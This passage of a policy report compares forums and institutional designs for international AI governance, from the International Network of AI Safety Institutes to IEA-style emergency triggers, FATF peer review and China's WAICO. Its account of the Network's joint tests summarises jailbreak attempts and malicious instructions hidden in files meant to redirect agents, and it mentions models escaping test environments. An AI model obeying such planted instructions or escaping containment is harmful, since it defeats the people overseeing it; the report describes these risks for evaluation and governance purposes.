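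Closing the gap would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The Council's staff are mostly lawyers and officials, and it has no laboratory for testing models. Its funding is fairly safe from American politics, since its European members pay nearly all of it. The convention could be useful later, when governments want common legal duties for AI systems already in use.

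### The International Network

The International Network is the only one of these forums whose members test models themselves, and the Paris signatories want to build on its work. It began with a statement of intent at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the US government hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco that November. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, describes the meeting in *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. The US institute became the first chair.

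The Network has no founding treaty. In its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the member institutes and government offices describe themselves as technical organisations. They can publish methods and run tests together, but they cannot order a company, or one another, to do anything. At the launch, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content. USAID, the American aid agency, was to provide $3.8 million of this, but the Trump administration closed the agency the following year.

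The members have published three joint tests. In the first, a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They learned mainly that small differences in method can change the results.

Singapore led the second, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against attempts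 to trick the model. A third model scored the answers, and human annotators then checked its scores. It worked reasonably well as a first filter but needed human supervision where the harm was subtle.

The third and largest exercise tested agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. In Singapore's strand, an agent passed if it refused a harmful order, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or completed an innocent task safely. Averaged across the languages, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller one about 23 per cent, far less than in the earlier tests of conversation. Two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

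Some of the most useful findings concern errors that a less careful tester would miss. The Canadian institute found that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English only because they failed to operate the tools they needed to do harm. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. In the hacking strand, faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. The exercise was also limited, because the fraud and leakage results come from a single run of each model in each language, and the agents worked with simulated tools.

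This work is valuable for learning how to test models, but it is still far from supervising frontier developers. Except for one closed model in the third exercise, the institutes tested models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, so they didn't need anyone's permission.

Technical skill is also unevenly spread among the Network's ten members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published records of all three exercises to trace who designed the tests and who ran them. The lead institutes always ran the models. Australia did so independently in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did in the third. The researchers found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and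 Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. A lack of money cannot fully explain this, since Canada is rich, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role. Still, a coalition that relies on the Network's staff would depend on a handful of institutes.

The reports on the second and third tests do not list the United States among the participants, although the British-led strand used hacking exercises that the US institute had adapted. The United States still stayed in the Network. It attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and hosted the next one in San Diego that December. There the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to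 share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The narrower subject probably made it easier for the United States to stay. China is unlikely to join soon, because the US institute lists countering authoritarian influence among its aims in its account of the San Diego meeting, published by NIST.

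Since then the members have concentrated on guidance. In early 2026 they agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should publish their methods and state how uncertain their results are. They also listed five open questions, including what evaluators should keep secret, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Canadian institute later proposed being open about aims and methods but withholding test material that could help someone build a weapon or hack a system. In July the Network completed its first best-practice document, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also work in pairs. South Korea and Singapore gave AI agents 12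 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, Singapore's AI Safety Institute reports.

An institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release, and in 2026 it turned out to need the American government's as well. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC. The British institute lost this access even though it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models and Britain was coordinating the Network at the time.

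Washington gave way in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. The mission statement had promised nobody access to a model, so Britain had no common rule to invoke and had to rely on its relationship with Washington. Kenya or Canada would have had much less leverage. A treaty would have helped only if the United States had joined it.

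Even the US institute may not see everything its own government sees. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before a release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are in charge, and NIST has a consultative role. The US institute has separate testing agreements with five developers, but Brookings says it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

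### How the forums compare

A coalition could begin work on shared evaluation methods in the International Network now and leave scientific assessment to the UN panel. No existing forum is ready to handle incident reporting. The OECD is the best candidate, provided that governments require developers to report incidents and agree to pass the reports on. The United States and China, the two most important governments, are already dealing with the subject outside these forums. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, Washington proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them. None of the six forums can verify what developers do, and Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods.

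| Forum | Mandate | Members | Who can block | Technical staff | Confidentiality | Money | What it could do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Broad, on AI policy | US but not China | Any member | Analysts, no model testers | Good experience in tax, little in AI | Dues, plus opt-in funding | Company reporting; an incident registry if governments supply reports |
| G7 | Whatever leaders choose | US but not China | Any member | None | No system of its own | No common budget | Launch an initiative |
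| G20 | Whatever leaders choose | US and China | Any member | None | No system of its own | No common budget | Discuss common principles in 2027 |
| UN | Assessment and dialogue; peace and security in the Council | Nearly all states | No single state in the Assembly; five in the Council | 40 panel experts, no model testers | Panel reports are public | Insecure after US cuts | Scientific assessment |
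| Council of Europe convention | Human rights; most pre-release research exempt | European and other states, not China | Any party can block an amendment | Lawyers, no model testers | Untried for model secrets | Fairly secure | Legal duties for AI already in use, once in force |
| International Network | Evaluation methods | Ten, including the US but not China | US government, for unreleased American models | Strong, but in a few institutes | Depends on each institute | National budgets | Shared evaluation methods |

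## Setting up a coalition inside a host organisation

The OECD is the most likely host for an AI incident registry, but a coalition that wanted one there would first have to overcome opposition from some members. It would then need a legal text, participants, money, a governing board, a voting rule and a way to admit countries from outside the OECD. The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) did nearly all of this in 1974, and the texts they adopted are public.

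The OECD already had a plan for oil emergencies when Arab producers cut supplies in late 1973. Its European members could share out scarce oil, but only by unanimous decision, and nobody formally proposed sharing. The 1994 official history of the International Energy Agency (IEA) attributes this failure to the unanimity rule, but also quotes Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first director, who thought the decisive problem was a lack of information. The IEA's founders therefore needed better data as well as a better way to make decisions.

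### Getting the host's consent

In December 1973 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed an energy group of the main consumer countries. After a conference in Washington the following February, officials negotiated in Brussels until November. They considered a wholly new organisation but preferred to house the group in the OECD, which had offices, legal immunities and staff who knew the oil market. They also feared that a new organisation would look like a confrontation with the oil producers.

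Only 16 of the OECD's 24 members were ready to join, and any of the other eight could veto the Agency. France worried the founders most, because it was the OECD's host country and had rejected the joint action programme and the follow-up group at the Washington conference. The Press' *New oil agency created* (1974) attributed France's stance to a policy of joining no group that might seem provocative to oil producers. The founders did not know whether the OECD's Council would approve their plan until shortly before the vote. When the Council voted on 15 November, France, Finland and Greece abstained. The other five countries that stayed out (Australia, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway and Portugal) supported the decision.

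The founders could have set up the Agency without the OECD. Their draft treaty already contained the members' duties and the voting rules. If the Council had refused, they would have deleted the references to the OECD and added clauses giving the Agency its own legal personality and immunities. A coalition on AI would benefit from drafting its text in the same way, so that a veto would delay the project by a few months rather than end it.

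An unfriendly member can also consent to a programme and then weaken it by changing the wording. In 1974, some within the OECD suggested dropping the word "autonomous", putting the Agency's staff under the OECD's secretary-general, and leaving its budget to the full Council. The founders gave the secretary-general a say in choosing the director but kept control of the staff and budget. The coalition should treat similar amendments to an AI programme as an early sign of trouble, however technical they look.

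### A decision and a treaty

The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation* (1974) is only a few pages long. It creates "an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation" and names the 16 participants. Their Governing Board can make decisions that bind them, and it writes its own voting rules. The Board reports to the Council every year, but the Council can give the Agency new responsibilities only if the Board proposes them.

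Three days later the 16 countries signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (published in the Dutch government's treaty series, the Tractatenblad, in 1975). The treaty required every member to hold enough oil to last 60 days without net imports, keep a plan ready for cutting consumption, and share oil in an emergency. The founders wanted these duties in a treaty because the OECD's European members had not fully kept an earlier, non-binding promise to hold oil stocks.

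Members applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, as far as their own laws allowed, although it entered into force only in January 1976. At its first meeting, the Board also adopted the whole programme as its own decision, which made it binding through the OECD as well. Japan considered itself sufficiently bound by that decision and did not ratify the treaty. A separate body could not have offered Japan this second route, because it has no host whose decisions already bind its members.

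A coalition can also persuade the host to adopt a decision, then find that the decision imposes no duties. For an incident registry, the signs would be a text that "encourages" governments to report "as appropriate", followed by months with hardly any reports.

### Opting in and paying

Countries were free to stay out of the IEA, but those that joined had to accept its core duties and could choose among its other activities. Any two or more members can start a special activity within the Agency's programme and agree on its costs among themselves. The treaty also lets them use a different voting procedure for it. Members that do not take part abstain and are not bound. An AI programme could similarly require every participant to report incidents and leave joint tests to the members with capable institutes.

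If members can also choose which core duties to accept, they gradually stop sharing a common set of obligations. The IEA's Board could exempt a member from a new obligation only by unanimous decision. It rarely did so, though it excused Canada and Australia from one chapter of its long-term energy programme. A growing number of such exemptions would show that members no longer agreed on the programme's purpose.

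Opt-in programmes at the OECD, such as PISA, have separate budgets in Part II of the organisation's budget, so they can run without contributions from every member. The OECD's administration pays the staff and handles the accounts. Under the rules described in the IEA's history, however, the Council still had to adopt these budgets unanimously, so a country that paid nothing towards a programme could block its funding. A coalition should check whether the Council's current rules still allow this before it relies on participants' funding.

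The founders of the IEA solved the problem with a clause on how its budget is adopted. The Board submits the budget to the OECD Council, where adoption requires only the agreement of the participating countries that voted for it in the Board. The other OECD members in effect agreed to abstain permanently on the Agency's budget. The IEA's history calls such a provision indispensable to the founders' agreement to put the Agency inside the OECD. The Agency can also accept voluntary contributions and carry unspent money for special activities into the next year.

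The OECD's work against bribery shows what can happen without such a clause. The U.S. Government had to persuade other OECD countries to join a consensus on increasing funding for monitoring compliance with the Anti-Bribery Convention. In 2003 the members reached a compromise that secured stable funding only through 2007. Funding that runs out every few years gives reluctant members repeated chances to bargain over the programme and makes experts harder to hire.

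### The board and its staff

The founders worried that governments would send their usual OECD delegates to the Board instead of senior energy officials with authority to decide. They had some reason for confidence because many of the Brussels negotiators moved straight to the Board. Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who had led the negotiations, chaired it for its first two years. On an AI board, the warning sign would be a delegate who had to consult their government before agreeing to anything, especially during an emergency.

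The IEA's staff belong to the OECD's secretariat and have its pay, benefits and immunities, but they answer to the IEA. Its Board appoints the executive director, with the OECD secretary-general's agreement. Sharing a secretariat gave the IEA experienced people at once, but the two organisations sometimes disagreed over recruitment. OECD staff boards tended to judge candidates by the OECD's usual standards, while the IEA wanted people for operational work, often government officials on contracts of about three years.

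A programme for AI incidents would probably have more trouble finding suitable people. If the host's salaries or grades did not attract engineers and the programme filled its technical posts with policy analysts instead, it would not be able to do its job.

The IEA also borrowed experts from industry. Under arrangements reproduced in the IEA's collection of its main decisions, oil company employees could join an emergency team under the Agency's direction. They were not allowed to pass confidential information to their own companies, except as their work on the team required. A registry could borrow engineers from AI developers on similar terms, but the risk would be greater because engineers can't forget how a rival trains its models, and that knowledge would stay useful for longer than oil supply figures do.

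### How an oil shortage set off emergency measures

The founders wanted the Agency to act even if its members hesitated. Under the treaty, emergency measures began when the group lost, or could reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of its normal consumption. Every member then had to cut its consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if the loss reached 12 per cent. Each member was entitled to its reduced consumption, minus the part of the shortage it had to cover from its own reserves. A country with more oil than its entitlement had to supply the excess to the others.

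A separate trigger applied if a single country lost so much oil that its consumption would fall by more than 7 per cent. The country had to bear the first 7 per cent itself, and the other members made up the rest.

The Agency's secretariat decided whether the shortage had reached the limit, after consulting the oil companies. A strict timetable followed:

1. Within 48 hours, a committee of the members met to check the data.
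2. Within another 48 hours, it reported to the Governing Board.
3. Within 48 hours of receiving the report, the Board met.
4. The Board then had 48 hours to stop, limit or postpone the measures.

If the Board did none of these, the measures stood, and members had 15 days to carry them out. The secretariat's finding was confirmed within eight days at most. The secretariat could not ignore a shortage, because any member could demand a finding and, if none was made within 72 hours, take its case to the committee and then to the Board.

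A single objection could block action under the OECD's old plan, whereas blocking action in the IEA required a large majority to vote against it.

### Calculating a vote

The founders gave every member three votes and divided another 100 among them according to how much oil each had consumed in 1973. Members that consumed more oil had more influence, but the smallest consumers still had some.

| Member in 1974 | Equal votes | Oil votes | Total |
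|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Japan | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| West Germany | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Italy | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ten other members | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| All 16 members | 48 | 100 | 148 |

To stop the measures in a general shortage, opponents needed at least 12 of the 16 countries and 60 per cent of the 148 votes, or 89.

Suppose every member except the United States and the United Kingdom had wanted to stop the emergency measures. These 14 countries would easily have met the first condition, but they would have had 148 − 51 − 9 = 88 votes, one too few, and the measures would have gone ahead. If Canada rather than the United Kingdom had sided with the United States, the opponents would have had 148 − 51 − 8 = 89 votes, enough to stop them.

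The United States could not have kept the measures in force alone, because the other 15 members had 97 votes between them. Any five countries could have done so, however little oil they used, because only 11 would have been left to vote against. When a single country was short of oil, the oil votes did not count and opponents needed 14 of the 16 countries, so the affected country could keep the measures in force with the support of two others.

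The founders did not want the United States, or the European Community's members as a group, to be able to win or block a vote on ordinary decisions alone. These decisions needed 60 per cent of all votes and at least half of the countries voting. New obligations required unanimity, so a majority could enforce the treaty but not add to it.

### What the IEA did with its powers

The Board has hardly ever counted votes. The chair usually judges whether enough members agree and then announces a conclusion. In December 1993 Australia, Canada and New Zealand refused to accept the Agency's next budget, and the Board adopted it by majority anyway. Any of the three could have blocked it under the OECD's usual rule. More often, members compromise because they know they would lose a vote, so the voting rule affects decisions even when nobody invokes it.

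The weights were harder to update than the founders intended. The treaty required the Board to review them every year, but 20 years later the Board was still using oil consumption from 1973, and no member had asked for a review.

The Agency had not used its automatic trigger by 1994 either. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 the Board relied on its general powers. The Agency has agreed on six collective releases of oil since it was founded, the largest in 2026. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February of that year, and oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell to less than a tenth of their earlier volume (IEA, 2026). An update by the IEA (2026) called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. On 11 March the Agency's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels (Oil & Gas Journal, *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East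 war disrupts supply*, 2026). Each member could release its oil over a period that suited its national circumstances.

The members could act because their governments already held more than 1.2 billion barrels of oil, and companies held another 600 million under government orders. The duty to prepare has been at least as useful as the trigger, and probably more so. Equivalent preparations for AI might be a tested method for containing an escaped model, secure contacts between governments, and a legal power in each country to make a developer shut a model down.

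### From an oil shortage to a capability threshold

Much of the IEA's emergency procedure would suit a capability threshold for AI. States could agree in advance on a threshold and a response, let staff judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and require a large majority to overrule them. They could set several levels, as the IEA did for oil supply losses of 7 and 12 per cent, and let any member demand a finding. In her essay for IPS Journal, Gabriela Ramos calls for an emergency mechanism in a future AI institution, and the IEA's treaty could serve as a rough draft of one.

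AI capability can't be measured the way the IEA measures oil. The IEA's staff can count barrels per day and compare them with average consumption over four recent quarters. Forecasting a shortage takes some judgement, but everyone agrees on the unit. AI capability has no such unit, and the International Network's joint tests showed that a small difference in method can easily change a score. A developer could therefore nearly always find a respectable technical reason to dispute a finding.

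The burden would also be less evenly shared. In an oil emergency every member had to save oil, and any of them might need help the next time. A capability threshold would usually affect one company in one country, whose government would have much more to lose than the other members. That government might refuse to join a programme in which the others could outvote it.

Oil measures end when supplies recover, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. An eight-day procedure is also fast enough for oil, because tankers take weeks to cross an ocean, but it could be much too slow for an AI agent that is already breaking into other organisations' computers.

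A further problem with weighting votes by computing power is that the United States could block every ordinary decision by itself, which the IEA's founders tried to prevent. Under the IEA's formula for 16 members, its share of about 75 per cent of computing power would give it 78 of 148 votes, or 53 per cent, and more if China were not in the group. The coalition would have to cap the largest member's votes. It would also have to recalculate the weights automatically, since nobody could expect figures from 2026 to be useful for 20 years.

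It would be safer to begin with a trigger that only calls a meeting, and to base it on events instead of scores. The event might be a model escaping its test environment, or a developer announcing that a model has reached a dangerous level. A finding that such an event had occurred would oblige members to meet within hours and the developer's government to share its evidence. States could still argue about how dangerous the model was, but they would do so at the meeting, not before agreeing to hold one.

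### Reviewing a country that cannot veto the result

An incident registry also depends on its members making their companies report. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery has a well-tested way to check such promises. Experts from other member countries examine how a government applies the Anti-Bribery Convention and meet people from outside government (OECD, 2024). The group then adopts a report by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot veto it. The reviews are compulsory, and the OECD publishes every report.

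According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, the exception covers monitoring reports but not other decisions, such as whether to admit new countries. It also removes only one veto, so an ally of the country under review can still hold out for milder wording. If reports became milder whenever two allies reviewed each other, the coalition would need a rule of consensus minus two, or a vote.

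Consensus minus one would suit an AI programme's routine checks. Examiners could find out whether a country has a legal reporting requirement, how quickly companies comply and whether the authorities ever punish those that don't, without having to measure a model's abilities. The method is too slow for emergencies, so the IEA's weighted votes and short deadlines are a better template there.

### Admitting states from outside the host

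The 1974 decision opened full membership of the IEA only to OECD countries and the European Communities. Other countries could have "appropriate relationships" with the Agency, but no vote. An AI coalition with the same rule could not give full membership to seven of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the September Call: Moldova, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa.

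The Anti-Bribery Convention is more open. According to an OECD presentation, it had 46 parties in 2024, eight of them from outside the OECD, and all the parties belong to the Working Group. The eight include Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Saudi Arabia, Mauritius and Ukraine took part without being parties. The OECD's tax framework admits even more non-members. A coalition on AI that wanted Singapore or Kenya as an equal member should provide for that in the founding decision, because any later change would need the host's consent again.

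Partial membership is possible too. Norway belonged to the OECD but expected to become a long-term oil exporter, so its interests differed from those of the other members. In February 1975 it signed a special agreement with the IEA, under which it joined the Agency's work on information, oil companies and long-term energy policy but kept the right to decide what to contribute in an emergency. It received three votes and could stay out of decisions that required unanimity, but not block them.

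A government with important AI developers might accept similar terms, which would let it share incident reports and join technical work without promising in advance to restrict its companies. The IEA's chairman rightly insisted that Norway's agreement set no precedent. If every important member of an AI coalition received such terms, none of them would be obliged to carry out the emergency measures.

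Outsiders are also exposed to disputes unrelated to the programme. In April 2022 the OECD's Council suspended Russia from the bribery group because of its war against Ukraine, although the group can still monitor Russia's compliance. A country such as China would have to consider that risk before entrusting incident reports to the OECD.

### Why nesting worked in 1974

The oil crisis hurt all the founders at about the same time, as consumers facing higher prices and the threat of another embargo. The United States led the effort and offered to share some of its own oil. The AI incidents of July 2026 alarmed many governments but did not put them all in the same position. For other countries, the United States is both a fellow victim and the main supplier of frontier models.

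The OECD members that stayed out of the Agency also let the others go ahead. Some were nearly ready to join, and France disliked the project but did not use its veto. By 1992 every OECD country except Iceland had joined, including France. An open fight in 1974 might have made it harder for the holdouts to join later.

The OECD had energy staff who could start work immediately. An incident registry would have to start with engineers on loan from national institutes, and a coalition can probably arrange those loans.

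The coalition has less control over whether the United States would abstain. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI but stayed in the International Network when the members narrowed its work to measurement. The coalition could find out fairly easily by showing American officials a draft limited to incident reports, with no threshold and no power over companies, before it asks the Council for anything.

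## Founding a separate body

A coalition can found its own body if American officials reject even a modest draft, or if no host will take on the job it wants done. Nobody outside the coalition can then veto the project or rewrite its budget. But the new body has to find its own offices, immunities and experienced staff, which the OECD provided to the founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) as soon as the OECD Council had voted. How much of this a separate body can get depends mainly on its founding instrument.

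### What a declaration, an agency agreement and a treaty can do

A summit declaration is the quickest way to found a new body, because officials can start work once heads of government agree on a paragraph. The paragraph is a political promise that creates no duties under international law, so no parliament has to ratify it. It also doesn't give the new body legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, own property and hire people in its own name. The Financial Stability Board worked without legal personality for almost four years after the G20's leaders announced it in 2009. In January 2013 its members turned it into an association under Swiss law, but it still depends on the Bank for International Settlements in Basel for staff and offices.

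Immunities matter to a body that keeps secrets about AI models. Lawyers suing a developer would want to see a registry of unrepaired weaknesses in frontier models, for example. Courts cannot normally order an international organisation that has immunities to hand over its files, and the police cannot search its premises. A body founded by declaration has to rely on a host organisation's immunities or persuade the country where it has its office to grant them by law.

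An agreement between agencies suits work that the agencies already have the power to do. Securities regulation offers a precedent for incident reporting. Since 2002, members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, have used a common memorandum to share evidence of fraud and market manipulation, including bank records. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator may sign only after other members have checked that its national law lets it obtain such evidence and send it abroad. More than 120 regulators have signed, and some countries changed their laws to qualify. An AI coalition could set a similar condition and admit only agencies that can compel developers to report incidents.

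An agency can only make commitments about what it controls. A testing institute can share its methods, but it has no say over trade policy and cannot stop its own government from giving it different work. Under President Trump, the American AI safety institute moved away from safety and towards national security and competitiveness, as Gabriela Ramos describes in Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, and no agreement with its foreign partners could have prevented that.

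Only a treaty binds states under international law, and a coalition that wants a lasting right to inspect other countries' facilities in practice needs one. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes furthest. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection, and the other has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspectors have immunities, and every member must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its own criminal law.

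The disadvantage is that the treaty must be ratified, and an American president needs two thirds of the Senate for a treaty of this kind. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, more than four years after the United States had signed it. Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. No member has ever demanded a surprise inspection under the convention, so even a strong formal right can be too awkward to use.

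A treaty on frontier AI would probably be harder to get approved in Washington. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes American AI policy as a mix of executive power and company blueprints, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". A president can join a body founded by declaration without asking the Senate, though the next president can leave it just as easily.

| Instrument | Binding force | Privileges for staff | Inspection rights | Ratification | Examples |
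|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Political promise only | None of its own; a host may lend them | Visits by consent | None | Financial Action Task Force, Financial Stability Board |
| Agreement between agencies | Usually none, and limited to powers the agencies already have | None | Each agency uses its own powers at home | None | IOSCO memorandum, International Network |
| Treaty | Binds the states that ratify it | Usually full immunities | Possible, if members agree to them | Usually by parliament; often two thirds of the Senate in the United States | International Atomic Energy Agency, Chemical Weapons Convention |

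Governments can also set up a body without a treaty and add one later. The Global Green Growth Institute, which advises developing countries on environmental policy, began in 2010 as a non-profit foundation under South Korean law and became a treaty organisation two years later. A coalition on AI could announce its body at a summit, leave the technical work to an agreement between institutes, and negotiate a treaty only for inspections. The risk is that governments will feel little pressure to finish the treaty if the body works tolerably well without it.

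### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had more influence than any other body founded by declaration. The G7's leaders created it in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits. They did so in a short paragraph of their summit declaration (Trager 2026). The FATF had 16 members and no treaty, and by April 1990 it had written 40 recommendations.

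The FATF still has no treaty, and the OECD still hosts it. Under its current recommendations, countries should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and find out who really owns companies. The FATF has no authority over banks, so national laws apply these rules to them.

FATF members check one another through peer reviews. A team of lawyers, bank supervisors and police officers from other countries studies the laws, spends about two weeks in the country questioning officials and banks, and writes a report for the full membership to debate, adopt and publish. The team grades whether the country has the right laws and institutions for each of the 40 recommendations and, separately, whether they work in practice for each of 11 desired outcomes. The FATF introduced the outcome grades in 2013, after it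 became clear that countries could pass every recommended law and hardly use them.

A country with very bad grades usually gets about a year to improve. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, one of several tests for very bad grades was receiving either of the two lowest grades on at least 20 recommendations. If serious faults remain, the members can put the country on the grey list. Its government then commits to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress, normally three times a year. To get off the list, the country must complete the plan and let a team visit to confirm the reforms are real.

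The black list is for the worst cases. In 2025 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to have their banks examine business with a blacklisted country more closely. In extreme cases, it also asks them to take countermeasures, such as forbidding the blacklisted country's banks to open branches.

### Does listing a country change what it does?

The FATF published its first list in June 2000, naming 15 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and the Bahamas. It added eight more the following year, and by October 2006 it had removed all 23 after they passed new laws. Some might have reformed anyway, so the record by itself is weak evidence that listing caused the reforms.

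In a more careful comparison, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listing substantially raised the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism, largely because international banks moved money out of listed countries. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the grey list. The exact figure is uncertain because countries with weak institutions tend both to get listed and to lose investors for other reasons.

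The members have also put pressure on one another. In 2000 they threatened to suspend Austria unless it abolished anonymous savings accounts, and it did. Three members, Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, have each spent time on the grey list since 2019. So have the United Arab Emirates and Kenya, which do not have seats of their own. Five of the 20 countries behind the September Call on frontier AI have therefore experienced the effects of being listed.

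No G7 country has ever been on either list. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this five years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A smaller country could hardly have done the same without risking being listed.

Laws have also improved faster than practice. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but many still struggled to prosecute serious cases. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms in 182 countries, asking for help in setting up a company that could not be traced to its owner. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms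 in rich countries, and several of those havens had been on the first list. This suggests that listing can change what companies do, and that the countries that write the list can escape its effects.

### The International Renewable Energy Agency

Germany, Denmark and Spain already belonged to the International Energy Agency (IEA) when they led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). They thought the IEA focused too much on oil, coal and nuclear power, and its forecasts had repeatedly underestimated wind and solar. It also excluded nearly all developing countries. The political scientist Thijs Van de Graaf argued in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* (2013) that older energy interests had captured the IEA, and that the founders wanted IRENA partly as a hedge against the IEA.

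On 26 January 2009, 75 states signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn. The United States, Japan and Britain held back at first, but all three had signed by the end of June. The signatories set up a preparatory commission, which hired staff and arranged a headquarters while parliaments considered the statute. The statute took effect in July 2010, after 25 countries had ratified it.

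IRENA was easy to join because it asked little of its members. It collects data, advises governments and trains officials, but it cannot set targets for a country or inspect anything. Its assembly decides substantive matters by consensus, which the statute treats as reached if no more than two members object. It has grown to about 170 members.

The founders gave up some control in return for this broad membership. Germany wanted the headquarters in Bonn, but the signatories chose Abu Dhabi, the capital of an oil exporter. Abu Dhabi had offered to pay much of the early cost and to lend $350 million for renewable energy projects in developing countries. The interim director, Hélène Pelosse, resigned in October 2010, before the assembly's first session. A treaty also does not prevent members from leaving. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from IRENA and dozens of other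 international organisations.

In 2012 the IEA, the older agency, launched a regular market report on renewables and signed a cooperation agreement with its new rival. The rapid growth of wind and solar may be enough to explain these changes, but competition probably encouraged them too.

A coalition on AI could copy IRENA if it found that the OECD or the UN neglected some useful and harmless job, such as training evaluators in poorer countries. The model is much less suitable for incident reporting, because a registry would contain few incidents without reports from American developers. IRENA's founders needed no company's secrets and could work without the United States until it joined.

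### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already founded a separate AI body by treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, ten of them African and 12 Asian, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia signed, but no member of the G7 or the European Union did. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the business outlet Yicai (2026).

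The Russian outlet 360.ru lists Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa among the original signatories to the Chinese-led organisation. Their leaders also signed the September Call, a mostly European appeal for a different organisation, so these governments apparently see no conflict between the two.

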